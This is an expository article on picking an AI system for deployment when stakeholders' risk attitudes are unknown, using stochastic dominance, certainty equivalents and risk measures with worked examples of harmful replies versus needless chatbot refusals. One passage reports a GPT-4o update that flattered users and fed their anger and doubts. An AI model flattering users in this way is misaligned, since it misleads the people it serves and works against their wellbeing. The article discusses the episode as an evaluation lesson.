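# Choosing among AI systems when the stakeholders' utility function is unknown

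## The selection problem and its basic terms

Selecting an AI system under an unknown utility function is a problem in decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain. The chooser has evaluation results for several candidate systems and must pick one to deploy without knowing how the people it will affect weigh its everyday benefits against its rare serious harms. A utility function would describe that weighing by giving each outcome a number, so that a person prefers the option with the higher expected number.

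*Learning Lotteries with Minimal Stakeholder Violations from Membership Queries* (Teh and Goldberg, 2026) uses a chatbot as an example. A strict version answers 0.2% of risky prompts harmfully and refuses 12% of harmless requests. A lenient version answers 1% of risky prompts harmfully and refuses 2% of harmless requests. If one request in a hundred is risky, then over 100,000 requests the strict version gives 8 fewer harmful replies than the lenient one and 9,900 more needless refusals, or roughly 1,240 extra refusals for each harmful reply prevented. Which version is better depends on how bad a harmful reply is compared with a refusal, and further testing can't determine that.

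Companies face this choice regularly. In April 2025 OpenAI had an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, that did well in automated evaluations and pleased the users who tried it, but some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI launched the update, saw it flatter users and feed their anger and doubts, and began withdrawing it on 28 April. The company later described the launch as "the wrong call" in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). In September 2026 it decided not to release another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, on safety grounds, according to Ray (2026) in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*. Anthropic chose a wider safety margin for its model Fable 5.1 because of the model's increased cyber capabilities, accepting that its filters would continue to block some harmless uses. Each decision implied some rate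 of exchange between harm and benefit, which the company may not have written down.

### Three systems and the terms for comparing them

In a small invented example, an evaluation scores each interaction by how well it turned out for the user, from 0 (worst) upward. There are three systems to choose from. Each has its own outcome distribution, which is the probability of each quality of outcome in its intended use.

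| System | Outcome distribution | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 or 6, with equal chance | 5 |
| B | 2 or 8, with equal chance | 5 |
| C | 8 with probability 0.99, 0 with probability 0.01 | 7.92 |

System A consistently produces unremarkable results. System B has the same average, but its results vary widely. System C produces excellent results 99 times in 100 and the worst possible result on the scale the other time.

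A system's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the probability of that outcome. In symbols, EU = Σ p(x)·u(x), where p(x) is the probability of outcome x and u(x) is its utility. The best choice can depend on how far apart the utilities are, as well as on their order. *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of a walker deciding whether to take an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60%. With the umbrella, the walker stays dry but has something to carry. Without it, the walker gets wet if it rains and otherwise stays dry with nothing to carry. If the utilities are 0 for getting wet, 5 for staying dry with the umbrella and 10 for staying dry without it, taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it has 4. If the utilities are instead 2, 4 and 8, the outcomes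 are ranked in the same order, but taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 4 and leaving it has 4.4. Stakeholders who rank all the outcomes the same way may therefore still disagree about which system to deploy.

The most important property of a utility function here is concavity, which means that each equal step up the scale adds no more utility than the step before. The square root is concave, for example, because going from 2 to 4 adds 0.59 and going from 6 to 8 adds only 0.38. A person with a non-decreasing, concave utility function is risk-averse, which means that a sure outcome is at least as good for them as a gamble with the same average. Under the square root, a sure 5 has utility 2.24, while System A and System B, which also average 5, have expected utilities of 2.22 and 2.12.

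Utilities are hard to interpret, so it helps to convert them back into scores. The certainty equivalent of a gamble is the sure outcome that a person finds exactly as good as the gamble. For the person with square-root utility, System B's certainty equivalent is 4.5. A certainty equivalent can be far below the gamble's average payoff. Machina (1990), in *Choice Under Uncertainty*, describes a classic coin-tossing game that pays $1 if the first head comes on the first toss, $2 if on the second, $4 if on the third and so on. The game's average payoff is infinite, but a person with $50,000 and a logarithmic utility function would value it at about $9.

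Here are the certainty equivalents of the three systems for four different people:

| Utility function | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| u(x) = x (indifferent to risk) | 5.00 | 5.00 | 7.92 |
| u(x) = √x (mildly risk-averse) | 4.95 | 4.50 | 7.84 |
| u(x) = x² (fond of risk) | 5.10 | 5.83 | 7.96 |
| u(0) = −500, rising in a straight line to u(2) = 2, then u(x) = x | 5.00 | 5.00 | 2.92 |

The last function is also concave. It represents someone who treats most of the scale as the first person does but regards a 0 as a catastrophe, and who puts C far below the other two.

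A chooser who cannot tell which of these people will use the system has to work with a utility class, the set of utility functions that the stakeholders might have, as far as the chooser knows. For example, the class might consist of functions like the last one but with different penalties, so that u(0) = −K. The expected utility of C is then 7.92 − 0.01K and that of A is 5, so C is better whenever K is below 292. If the chooser is sure that K lies between 0 and 100, C is better under every function in the class. If K might be anything up to 1,000, C is better under some functions and A under others, and the evaluation results cannot resolve the difference.

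A failure rate of 1% is high for a deployed product, but the difficulty fades at lower rates only if the penalty for a failure has a limit. At one failure in 10,000, the break-even penalty rises to 29,992. That penalty is large, but a death is also far worse than a mediocre answer about a recipe.

### What an average score assumes

Benchmarks usually report one number per system. If that number is a mean score, ranking systems by it assumes the utility function u(x) = x, so a fall from 8 to 0 counts as exactly four times a fall from 8 to 6. That may be right, but it needs an argument. Ranking by the mean also leaves A and B tied. *Beyond Expectations* (Cen, Mei and colleagues, 2024) makes the general complaint about machine learning that maximising an expectation cannot separate options with equal expectations and drastically different outcomes.

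A pass rate carries a stranger assumption. It is the expected value of a function that jumps from 0 to 1 at the pass mark and is flat everywhere else. *Practical, Utilitarian Algorithm Configuration* (2025) contains the same identity for a neighbouring problem, choosing among computer programs by their running time: with a utility function that drops from 1 to 0 at a deadline, a program's expected utility is just its probability of finishing by then. On the three systems, the choice of pass mark settles the ranking:

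| Pass mark | A passes | B passes | C passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| 3 | 100% | 50% | 99% |
| 5 | 50% | 50% | 99% |
| 7 | 0% | 50% | 99% |

System A goes from joint first to last without any change in its behaviour. All scores below the pass mark also count the same, so a tester who sets the mark at 5 treats A's 4 and C's 0 as equally bad.

In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 166 (79%) rely mainly or wholly on pass–fail proportions. Only 36 distinguish levels of severity, and only 14 of those give a principled justification for the levels. The other 22 base them on their developers' own judgement or on labels from a language model, or give no reason.

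Averaging across several tests adds another hidden choice, which is how much weight to give each test. *Sampling Preferences Yields Simple Trustworthiness Scores* (2025) averaged the results within two collections of trustworthiness tests. GPT-4 came first in TrustLLM (80.6%), and Llama-2 came first in DecodingTrust (71.5%). A user can't tell from either average which model suits their own priorities. Averages can also hide bad failures. *Risk Aware Benchmarking of Large Language Models* (Nitsure, Mroueh and colleagues, 2024) ranked a set of language models on eight automatic metrics. Flan-T5 came sixth by mean win rate, a common summary of how often a model beats the others, but close to last under every ranking that accounted for the whole distribution of its scores.

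### Why the utility function stays unknown

One way to deal with an unknown utility function is to measure it. Decision analysts can do this with what Machina describes as the fractile method. The analyst assigns utility 0 to the worst outcome and 1 to the best, then asks the person for the certainty equivalent of an even gamble between them, meaning the sure outcome they consider equally good. If the worst outcome is 0, the best is 8, and the person answers 3, then 3 has utility ½. The certainty equivalent of an even gamble between 0 and 3 has utility ¼, the certainty equivalent of one between 3 and 8 has utility ¾, and further questions fill in the rest of the curve.

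Stakeholders' utility functions are often unknown because nobody has asked about them. This kind of ignorance is the easiest to fix, but asking takes work. As Teh and Goldberg point out, a customer will not hand over private test data, and a regulator's standard may exist only as legal text. Such stakeholders can accept or reject a concrete proposal, but a single answer may require an evaluation run or a human review. A developer with thousands of customers will consult only some of them at best.

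People sometimes cannot say what they prefer, even when asked. The best-known evidence is an experiment by Tversky and Kahneman, which Machina reports. Subjects chose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600 people. One group chose between saving 200 for certain and a one-third chance of saving all 600, and 72% took the certain option. A second group chose between 400 certain deaths and a one-third chance that nobody would die. This is the same choice in different words, but 78% took the gamble. Someone fitting utility functions to these answers would call the first group risk-averse and the second risk-seeking.

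A related finding by Lichtenstein and Slovic bears directly on the fractile method. They gave people pairs of gambles, one with a likely small win and one with an unlikely large win. In one experiment, 127 of 173 subjects put a higher selling price on the large-win gamble in every pair in which they had chosen the other one. The economists Grether and Plott tried to discredit the result but reproduced it. Economists and psychologists disagree about whether people have one underlying ordering that is cyclic (they prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A), or whether choosing and pricing are separate mental processes, in which case there is no single function to recover. Machina leaves open how far such effects carry over from the laboratory to real markets. That is a fair reservation, but a survey about acceptable chatbot behaviour looks much more like a laboratory questionnaire than a market. Inferring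 people's values from their behaviour, as much alignment research tries to do, has its own difficulties.

Finally, there may be many stakeholders whose utility functions are fully known but differ. In Teh and Goldberg's example, a safety team will accept harmful replies to at most 0.5% of risky prompts, a hospital will accept refusals of at most 9% of harmless requests, and a regulator caps harmful replies at 0.3%. Neither version of the chatbot meets all three limits, nor does any random mixture of the two, so asking the stakeholders more questions would not resolve the conflict.

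Even trained specialists differ in this way. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), clinicians agreed with one another 71–77% of the time on whether its models' replies about mental health, suicide and emotional reliance were desirable. Some of that disagreement is surely about facts, such as how a reply would affect a patient, rather than values. The company also estimated that in a given week, 0.15% of its users have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning, and 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Those users bear much of the risk of a bad reply in such conversations, while everyone else gets most of the everyday benefit.

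Suppose you must choose whether to deploy system A, B or C for people you have never met. You know they prefer higher scores to lower ones, but you know nothing about their attitude to risk.

### Where dominance reasoning came from

Economists faced the same problem in choosing investments, where an adviser rarely knows a client's utility function. In the late 1960s they worked out when the adviser can do without it. If every utility function in a broad class favours one prospect over another, the first dominates the second, and the adviser needs to know only that the client's function belongs to that class. Hadar and Russell's *Rules for ordering uncertain prospects* (*American Economic Review*, 1969) set out such rules. Hanoch and Levy published theirs in the same year, and Rothschild and Stiglitz defined in 1970 what it means for one prospect to be riskier than another. The underlying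 comparison of distributions is older, and Cen and colleagues credit it to statistical work by Mann and Whitney in 1947. Machine learning adopted dominance slowly, partly because it leaves some pairs of options unranked and so gives an optimiser no single quantity to maximise. In 2024 Cen and colleagues still described its applications there as scarce. That same year Nitsure and colleagues used it to compare language models, and by March 2026 *Safe RLHF Beyond Expectation* had used it to train them, with a dominance condition on the whole distribution of a model's safety costs.

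## First-order and second-order stochastic dominance

The first two orders of stochastic dominance matter most for choosing a system. If system X dominates system Y at first order, nobody who wants higher scores would prefer Y. If X dominates Y at second order, nobody who wants higher scores and is risk-averse would prefer Y. A chooser can check for either using only the two systems' outcome distributions.

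### First-order dominance

System X dominates system Y at first order if X passes at least as often as Y wherever the tester sets the pass mark. As Lee and Whang (2024) set out in *PySDTest*, there are three equivalent ways to say this formally:

- At every score t, X is no more likely than Y to score t or less. In symbols, F_X(t) ≤ F_Y(t) for all t, where F is the cumulative distribution function, the probability of an outcome of at most t.
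- At every share p, X's quantile is at least as high as Y's. In symbols, Q_X(p) ≥ Q_Y(p) for all p, where Q(p) is the lowest score t at which F(t) reaches p.
- X's expected utility is at least as high as Y's for every non-decreasing utility function.

The first two versions describe the same curve, the first read up from the score axis and the second read across from the probability axis. The second version implies the third. If each system's outcomes are lined up from worst to best and X is at least as good at every position, anyone who likes higher scores does at least as well with X at every position, and therefore on average. The third version implies the first because it also covers the pass–fail utility function that is 0 up to t and 1 above it, whose expected value is the pass rate, 1 − F(t). If Y had the higher pass rate at any t, a person with that utility function would prefer Y.

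None of System A (4 or 6), System B (2 or 8) and System C (8 with probability 0.99, otherwise 0) dominates another at first order, because in each pair, which system passes more often depends on the pass mark. A version of C that failed 0.5% of the time instead of 1% would dominate C, so fixing a bug without changing anything else can produce first-order dominance. First-order dominance is harder to find between systems built by different teams. When Nitsure and colleagues plotted the quantiles of their language models' combined scores, they found no clear ordering and turned to second-order dominance instead.

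### Second-order dominance

If the chooser knows that the stakeholders are risk-averse, the people who would pick B over A for the sake of its 8s drop out of the utility class. Fewer utility functions have to agree, so more pairs of systems become comparable. Again there are three equivalent definitions of X dominating Y:

- At every target t, X's mean shortfall is no larger than Y's. The mean shortfall is the average amount by which a system misses the target, E max(t − X, 0), counting a hit as a miss of zero.
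- At every share p, X's tail average (the mean of its worst outcomes, making up a share p of the total) is at least as high as Y's.
- X's expected utility is at least as high as Y's for every non-decreasing, concave utility function.

Textbooks usually write the first version with integrals, requiring the area under F_X up to t to be no larger than the area under F_Y up to t. An outcome x below the target t adds its probability to F from x to t, which adds a strip of width t − x to the area. These strips add up to the mean shortfall, so the two conditions are the same.

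*Increasing Risk* (Rothschild and Stiglitz, 1970) reports that Hadar and Russell, and also Hanoch and Levy, had recently proved that the integral condition is equivalent to agreement among risk-averse people. The survey *Stochastic Dominance and Expected Utility* (1992) traces forms of stochastic dominance back to at least 1932.

The capped average, E min(X, t), is the mean after every score above t is lowered to t, and it is easier to calculate by hand than the mean shortfall. It equals t minus the mean shortfall, so X dominates Y if X's capped average is at least as high as Y's at every cap t.

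| Cap t | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.98 |
| 4 | 4 | 3 | 3.96 |
| 6 | 5 | 4 | 5.94 |
| 8 | 5 | 5 | 7.92 |

System A's capped average is at least as high as B's in every row. Between these caps, each system's capped average changes in a straight line, so checking the rows is enough to show that A dominates B at second order. An example in Guan, Huang and Wang (2024), *A new characterization of second-order stochastic dominance*, uses the fact that only caps equal to a possible outcome of the supposedly dominated system need checking. For B, those caps are 2 and 8.

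System C is behind both of the others at a cap of 2 and ahead of both at 6 and 8, so it is incomparable with each of them. The tail averages give the same verdict:

| Worst share of outcomes | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| 2% | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| 50% | 4 | 2 | 7.84 |
| 75% | 4.67 | 4 | 7.89 |
| 100% | 5 | 5 | 7.92 |

C has a better tail average than A at every share above 2%, and than B above about 1.3%, but it dominates neither because its tail average is worse at smaller shares. When tail averages cross, there are always two risk-averse people who would choose differently. Here, one is indifferent to risk and chooses C for its higher mean, and the other cares only about scores below 2 and chooses A.

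Second-order dominance, unlike first-order dominance, can change when scores are rescaled in a way that preserves their ranking. If a tester reports the square of each score, the ranking of outcomes and all first-order comparisons stay the same. But A now yields 16 or 36, with a mean of 26, and B yields 4 or 64, with a mean of 34, so A no longer has second-order dominance over B. Risk aversion is always relative to a particular scale, so a chooser who relies on second-order dominance needs a reason to think that equal steps on that scale are worth comparing.

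### Why capped averages are enough

Comparing capped averages is enough to check all the infinitely many utility functions in the third definition. This is because every non-decreasing, concave function on a bounded range is, up to a constant, a weighted sum of functions min(x, t) with non-negative weights.

The catastrophe-averse person of the previous section is a good place to start. Their utility function rises from −500 at a score of 0 to 2 at a score of 2, which is a slope of 251, and has a slope of 1 from there on. Two capped functions reproduce it:

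u(x) = −500 + 250·min(x, 2) + min(x, 8)

Below 2 both terms rise with x, and their slopes add up to 251. Between 2 and 8 the first term is capped, so only the second rises, with slope 1. The person's expected utility is therefore −500, plus 250 times the capped average at 2, plus the capped average at 8. For C that is −500 + 495 + 7.92 = 2.92, and for A it is −500 + 500 + 5 = 5, as before. C's capped average at 2 is only 0.02 lower than A's, but this person's utility function multiplies that difference by 250.

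The construction works for any utility function made of straight pieces. Let the scores run from 0 to M. Let the function have slope s₁ up to t₁, slope s₂ from t₁ to t₂, and so on, until the last piece, with slope sₙ, ends at tₙ = M. Because the function is concave, the slopes never increase from one piece to the next. Because it is non-decreasing, the last slope is not negative. Then

u(x) = u(0) + (s₁ − s₂)·min(x, t₁) + (s₂ − s₃)·min(x, t₂) + … + sₙ·min(x, tₙ)

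We can check this on the third piece, where the first two terms have reached their caps and no longer change. The other terms still rise, and their slopes add up to (s₃ − s₄) + (s₄ − s₅) + … + sₙ. Everything cancels except s₃, which is the slope the function should have. The same cancellation happens on every other piece, and both sides equal u(0) at x = 0. Each weight is either a drop in slope or the final slope, so none is negative.

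Curved functions such as the square root need one more step. If the two systems have finitely many possible scores between them, the expected utilities depend only on the utilities of those scores. Replacing the curve with straight lines between its points at those scores therefore leaves both expected utilities unchanged and keeps the function concave and non-decreasing. For continuous scores, one joins more and more points and takes the limit. If the curve is smooth, the weight on min(x, t) is −u″(t), which measures how sharply the curve bends at t, with an additional weight of u′(M) on the cap at M.

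The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so X's expected utility minus Y's is a weighted sum of the differences between their capped averages, and u(0) cancels. If X's capped average is at least as high as Y's at every t, none of these terms is negative, and X's expected utility is at least as high as Y's. The converse also holds, because min(x, t) is itself non-decreasing and concave. If X has the lower capped average at some t, a person whose utility function is min(x, t) prefers Y. Rothschild and Stiglitz used the same functions in their proof, written as max(t − x, 0), and thanked David Wallace for the simplification.

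The tail averages remain. Ogryczak and Ruszczyński, in *Dual Stochastic Dominance and Related Mean-Risk Models* (2002), connect them to the shortfalls with a formula from convex analysis:

p × (tail average at p) = the largest value, over all t, of p·t − E max(t − X, 0)

The expression on the right is largest when t is the p-quantile. For example, for the worst 2% of C, t = 8 gives 0.16 − 0.08 = 0.08, and dividing by 0.02 gives the 4 in the table. If X's mean shortfall is no larger than Y's at every target, the expression is at least as large for X as for Y at every t, so its maximum is also at least as large for X. A matching formula computes the mean shortfalls from the tail averages, which proves the converse.

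### Dominated systems as added risk

Rothschild and Stiglitz considered four plausible meanings of "Y is more variable than X": Y is X plus noise, every risk-averse person prefers X, Y has more weight in its tails, or Y has a greater variance. They proved that, for distributions with the same mean, the first three are equivalent to each other but not to the fourth.

System B can be built from System A by replacing each of A's scores with a gamble that has the same average. A score of 4 becomes a gamble that gives 2 with probability 2/3 and 8 with probability 1/3. A score of 6 becomes a gamble that gives 2 with probability 1/3 and 8 with probability 2/3. The result is 2 or 8 with equal chance, which is System B. Anyone who prefers a sure score to a gamble with the same average must therefore prefer A.

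The version about tails uses what Rothschild and Stiglitz call a mean-preserving spread, which moves probability outward from the middle of a distribution in both directions without changing the mean. A single spread turns A into B by moving half of the probability from 4 to 2 and the other half from 6 to 8. For distributions with equal means, X dominates Y exactly when a series of such spreads turns X into Y or brings it arbitrarily close to Y. Rothschild and Stiglitz's original proof contained a mistake. Petrakis and Rasmusen (1992) repaired it with a simpler kind of spread that changes the probability at three points rather than four. Leshno, Levy and Spector (1997) corrected the construction differently and confirmed that all the original paper's conclusions stand.

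If the means differ, X dominates Y if and only if one can get from X to Y by first lowering some scores and raising none, and then adding noise that averages zero whatever the lowered score was. Lam (2021) states the general result for losses in *On the Impossibility of Statistically Improving Empirical Optimization*.

Second-order dominance helps in judging updates to a system. Suppose an update takes one point off each of A's 4s and adds one point to each of its 6s. The mean stays at 5, and half of the users are better off. Guan and colleagues' main theorem is that the old system dominates the new one if, for every score x, the average change among interactions that originally scored x or less is zero or negative. Here the average change is −1 among the 4s and 0 over all interactions, so every risk-averse stakeholder would like the old version at least as much as the new one. A risk-averse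 stakeholder could prefer an update that makes good answers better and bad answers worse only if it also raises the mean.

### The mean and the worst case

Often a chooser can rule out dominance without checking every cap. If X dominates Y at second order, two things must be true.

For X to second-order dominate Y, X's mean must be at least as high as Y's. Everyone with a non-decreasing, concave utility function must find X at least as good as Y, and that includes risk-neutral people, because u(x) = x is non-decreasing and weakly concave.

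X's worst outcome must also be at least as good as Y's. If the cap is set at Y's worst outcome, m, then Y's capped average is exactly m, because every outcome of Y is m or better. If X had any chance of scoring below m, its capped average would be lower than m, and X would not dominate. The tail averages lead to the same condition, because they approach the worst outcome as the share p shrinks towards zero.

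C fails the worst-case condition against both A and B, since its worst outcome is 0 while A never scores below 4 and B never scores below 2. C therefore dominates neither. A and B don't dominate C either, because their mean of 5 is lower than C's mean of 7.92, so C is incomparable with both.

C cannot achieve dominance by scoring higher in its good cases. If it scored a million instead of 8 in those cases, its capped average at 2 would still be 0.99 × 2 = 1.98. Making the failure rarer doesn't help either, because even at one failure in a billion the capped average is slightly below 2. The utility class sets no limit on the penalty for a 0, so some people in it find even this failure rate unacceptable. Most choosers would think this too strict. The usual remedy, almost dominance, excludes the most extreme of these people.

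Any real chatbot presumably has some chance of giving the worst reply on the scale, so any two would have the same worst outcome. If there are finitely many possible scores and the cap is set just above the worst one, the system that gives the worst reply more often has the lower capped average. It therefore cannot dominate the other, however good its other replies are.

For the strict and lenient chatbots from the previous section, we score a harmful reply 0, a needless refusal r and everything else 1. The lenient version produces more harmful replies, so it cannot dominate. The strict version can dominate only if its mean score is at least as high as the lenient version's. That requires r to be above about 0.9992, because the strict version makes 9,900 more needless refusals and only 8 fewer harmful replies. Neither version dominates the other unless a needless refusal scores almost as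 high as an answer.

### Risk measures that agree with dominance

Second-order dominance requires a comparison at every cap, but people who run evaluations usually prefer one number per system. Many such measures combine the mean with a penalty for risk. A measure is consistent with dominance if it never ranks a dominated system above the one that dominates it.

By definition, tail averages are consistent with second-order dominance at every share p, and so is the worst outcome, which is their limit as p approaches zero. Quantiles are consistent with first-order dominance but not with second-order dominance. At p = 75%, for example, A's quantile is 6 and B's is 8, even though A second-order dominates B. Value at risk, the quantile that banks use to measure losses, has the same limitation.

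The mean minus the absolute semideviation is also consistent. The absolute semideviation is the average amount by which outcomes fall below the mean, which is the mean shortfall with the system's own mean as the target. *From stochastic dominance to mean-risk models* (Ogryczak and Ruszczyński, 1999) proves consistency in a few steps. Suppose X dominates Y, and let S(t) be the mean shortfall at target t.

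1. X's semideviation is S_X at X's mean. Because X dominates Y, this is no larger than S_Y at the same target.
2. X's mean is at least as high as Y's. Raising a target by one point increases the mean shortfall by at most one point. So S_Y at X's mean is at most Y's semideviation plus the difference between the two means.
3. X's semideviation therefore exceeds Y's by no more than X's mean exceeds Y's. Rearranged, X's mean minus its semideviation is at least as high as Y's.

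The result also holds if the penalty is the semideviation multiplied by a weight between 0 and 1. It holds too for the standard semideviation, which is calculated by squaring the amounts below the mean, averaging them over all outcomes and taking the square root. *On consistency of stochastic dominance and mean–semideviation models* (2001), by the same two researchers, shows that a weight above 1 can produce contradictions.

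A measure consistent with dominance never ranks a dominated system above the one that dominates it, but a higher score doesn't imply dominance. The mean minus the absolute semideviation is 4.5 for A, 3.5 for B and 7.84 for C, which correctly ranks A above B. It also ranks C first, while the tail average at 1% ranks C last. Both measures are consistent with dominance, but they disagree about C because dominance doesn't determine its rank. Choosing between them therefore means deciding how much a rare failure matters.

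Standard deviation is a different case. Nitsure and colleagues describe the mean paired with the standard deviation as the ubiquitous way of combining average and risk in machine learning, yet the mean minus the standard deviation can contradict even first-order dominance:

| System | Mean | Standard deviation | Mean minus standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| D: always 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| E: 2 with probability 0.9, 8 with probability 0.1 | 2.6 | 1.8 | 0.8 |

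E is never worse than D and is sometimes much better, but it gets the lower figure because the standard deviation counts scores above the mean as risk. A smaller weight on the standard deviation does not remove the problem. With a weight of 0.1, E still ranks below D if its chance of scoring 8 is under about 1%. The absolute semideviation also rises when E's mean rises, but never by more than the mean does. E's mean minus its absolute semideviation is 2.06, compared with 2 for D.

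Standard deviation is safe in some cases. If two systems have the same mean and one dominates the other, the dominating system never has the larger standard deviation. Ogryczak and Ruszczyński also proved that the mean minus the standard deviation is consistent when both distributions are symmetric, but evaluation scores with rare, severe failures are far from symmetric.

Even with equal means, a lower variance does not imply dominance. A system that scores 5 with probability 0.8, and 0 or 10 with probability 0.1 each, has the same mean as B (5) and a lower variance (5 against 9). But it sometimes scores 0, which B never does, so some risk-averse people prefer B.

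If only one system has the highest value on a consistent measure, no other candidate dominates it. If several tie for the highest value, one of them may dominate another. A and B tie on the mean, which is a consistent measure, and a chooser who tossed a coin between them would pick the dominated system half the time. For ties on the mean minus a weighted semideviation, Ogryczak and Ruszczyński recommend taking the system with the smaller standard deviation. This is safe because, among tied systems, one can dominate another only if their means are equal. The same rule correctly selects A, whose standard deviation is 1, over B, whose standard deviation is 3.

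## Which utility functions the class should contain

A dominance verdict covers every utility function in the chosen class, but none outside it. Enlarging the class makes each verdict safer, because fewer stakeholders can be exceptions, but also makes verdicts rarer, because more people have to agree. For example, the class of all risk-averse people yields no verdict between System C (8 with probability 0.99, otherwise 0) and System A (4 or 6 with equal chance), because some of them fear a 0 enough to choose A, while others prefer C.

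The functions u(x) = −exp(−ax) give a rough idea of how strong that fear has to be. Their marginal utility, the value of a little more score, falls at the rate a per point. Economists call this rate absolute risk aversion, and it equals −u″(x)/u′(x) for any smooth utility function. At a = 0.5, C has a certainty equivalent of 7.14 and A has 4.76. At a = 1, both have certainty equivalents of about 4.57, with C very slightly ahead, and preference switches from C to A near this value. At a = 2, C has 2.30 and A has 4.34. A person with a = 1 is already cautious, valuing the point from 0 to 1 about 1,100 times as much as the point from 7 to 8.

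### Third and higher orders

Adding conditions on higher derivatives is one way to shrink the risk-averse class. First-order dominance requires u′ ≥ 0, second-order dominance adds u″ ≤ 0, and third-order dominance adds u‴ ≥ 0, with the signs continuing to alternate at higher orders. The third condition keeps people whose marginal utility falls quickly at low scores and more slowly at high ones. It excludes people with a utility function such as min(x, 4), who value every point equally up to 4 and place no value on points above that.

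Suppose System G scores 2 with probability 3/4 and 6 otherwise, while System H scores 4 with probability 3/4 and 0 otherwise. Both have a mean of 3 and a variance of 3. Neither dominates at second order, because H has the higher average when scores are capped at 4 (3 against 2.5) and G has the higher average when they are capped at 2 (2 against 1.5). G dominates at third order, because its mean squared shortfall is never larger than H's at any target. This test follows the formulation in *Higher-Order Stochastic Dominance Constraints in Optimization* (Lakshmanan, Pichler and Kopa, 2025), which squares each shortfall before averaging. Lee and Whang describe third-order dominance as reflecting a taste for positive skewness, meaning a preference for rare surprises to be good ones.

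However, no finite order ranks C against A, because the class at every order includes people who disagree about them. The person with a = 2, who chooses A, always belongs because the successive derivatives of −exp(−ax) alternate in sign. The risk-neutral person, who chooses C, always belongs too. Lakshmanan and colleagues also define an infinite order, which ranks A above C because it compares only the worst outcomes, but it would do so even if C almost never failed.

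Another drawback of going beyond third order is that the verdict depends on the range of outcomes over which the utility functions must satisfy the conditions, as *The reference interval in higher-order stochastic dominance* (2024) proves. For example, one system can dominate another at fourth order when the scale runs to 100 but not when it stops at 10, even if neither system ever scores above 10.

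### Limits on risk aversion

A more direct remedy is to exclude people above some level of risk aversion. Rothschild and Stiglitz had defined one prospect as riskier than another if everyone at least as risk-averse as a risk-neutral person likes it no better. In the 1970s the economist Jack Meyer generalized this definition by allowing any person to replace the risk-neutral one as the benchmark. His *Choice Among Distributions* (1977) set lower and upper limits on absolute risk aversion, −u″/u′, which excludes everyone whose risk aversion falls outside those limits at any score.

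With an upper limit of 1 and no lower limit, C beats A for everyone left in the class. The proof starts from a formula for the difference in expected utility:

EU(C) − EU(A) = ∫ u′(x)·[F_A(x) − F_C(x)] dx

The bracket is the probability that C scores above x minus the probability that A does. It equals −0.01 for x below 4, 0.49 for x between 4 and 6, and 0.99 for x between 6 and 8.

1. Take any increasing utility function u with absolute risk aversion of at most 1 everywhere. Divide its marginal utility by that of −exp(−x), which is exp(−x), and call the ratio w(x).
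2. The ratio w grows at a rate of 1 minus the person's absolute risk aversion. That rate is never negative, so w never falls.
3. Compared with the exponential person, then, this person puts a relative weight of at most w(4) on scores below 4, where C does worse, and at least w(4) on scores above 4, where C does better.
4. C's advantage for this person is therefore at least w(4) times its advantage for the exponential person. At a = 1 that advantage is small but positive, so this person prefers C too.

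The proof also covers risk-neutral and risk-seeking people, because their absolute risk aversion is zero or less. The same argument in reverse shows that everyone whose absolute risk aversion is at least 1.01 at every score prefers A. *Stochastic Dominance and Absolute Risk Aversion* (Caballé and Esteban, 2007) proved that any two distributions have such a threshold, above which all risk-averse people rank them the same way. The argument leaves undetermined only the preferences of people whose absolute risk aversion is below 1.01 at some scores and above it at others.

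A cap of any size on absolute risk aversion excludes the catastrophe-averse person of the earlier sections. That person's marginal utility drops abruptly at a score of 2 and is constant elsewhere, so their absolute risk aversion is infinite at that score and zero everywhere else.

The cap is hard to set. A cap of 1 per point becomes 0.1 if the tester reports the same scores on a scale ten times as long, and few stakeholders could say whether their own figure exceeds it. Leshno and Levy (2002), in *Preferred by "All" and Preferred by "Most" Decision Makers*, make a similar complaint about Meyer's approach, though they grant that it is more intuitive than their own, which limits marginal utility itself.

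### Almost dominance

Leshno and Levy's rule has a tolerance ε between 0 and ½. The class contains every non-decreasing utility function whose marginal utility is never more than 1/ε − 1 times its lowest value. The violation ratio is the area between the two cumulative distribution functions where X's is above Y's, divided by the total area between them. Leshno and Levy proved that X has at least as much expected utility as Y under every function in the class exactly when this ratio is at most ε.

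For C against A, the area against C is 0.01 × 4 = 0.04, and the area in its favour is 0.49 × 2 + 0.99 × 2 = 2.96. The area against C is therefore a fraction ε = 0.04/3.00 of the total, or about 0.013, and 1/ε − 1 is 74. So C is at least as good as A for every non-decreasing utility function whose marginal utility varies by a factor of at most 74. In the integral above, even weighting the 0.04 by 74 times as much as the 2.96 only makes the two balance.

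No larger factor would work. Someone whose marginal utility is 74 up to a score of 4 and 1 above it has utilities of 0, 296, 298 and 300 at scores of 0, 4, 6 and 8. Their expected utility is 297 for both systems. If their marginal utility below 4 were any higher, they would choose A.

As ε approaches 0, the class grows and the rule approaches ordinary first-order dominance. As ε approaches ½, only risk-neutral people remain and the rule becomes a comparison of means. A chooser should check how a published ratio was calculated before converting it into a factor. Nitsure and colleagues, for instance, square the gaps between quantiles, so the formula 1/ε − 1 does not apply to their ratio of 0.016 for C against A.

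Limiting the variation in marginal utility to a factor of 74 excludes different people than capping absolute risk aversion does. The person with exponential utility and a = 1 prefers C and satisfies the cap, but their marginal utility varies by a factor of about 3,000 between 0 and 8. Someone whose marginal utility drops abruptly from 50 to 1 also prefers C, and they exceed the cap even though their marginal utility varies by less than a factor of 74.

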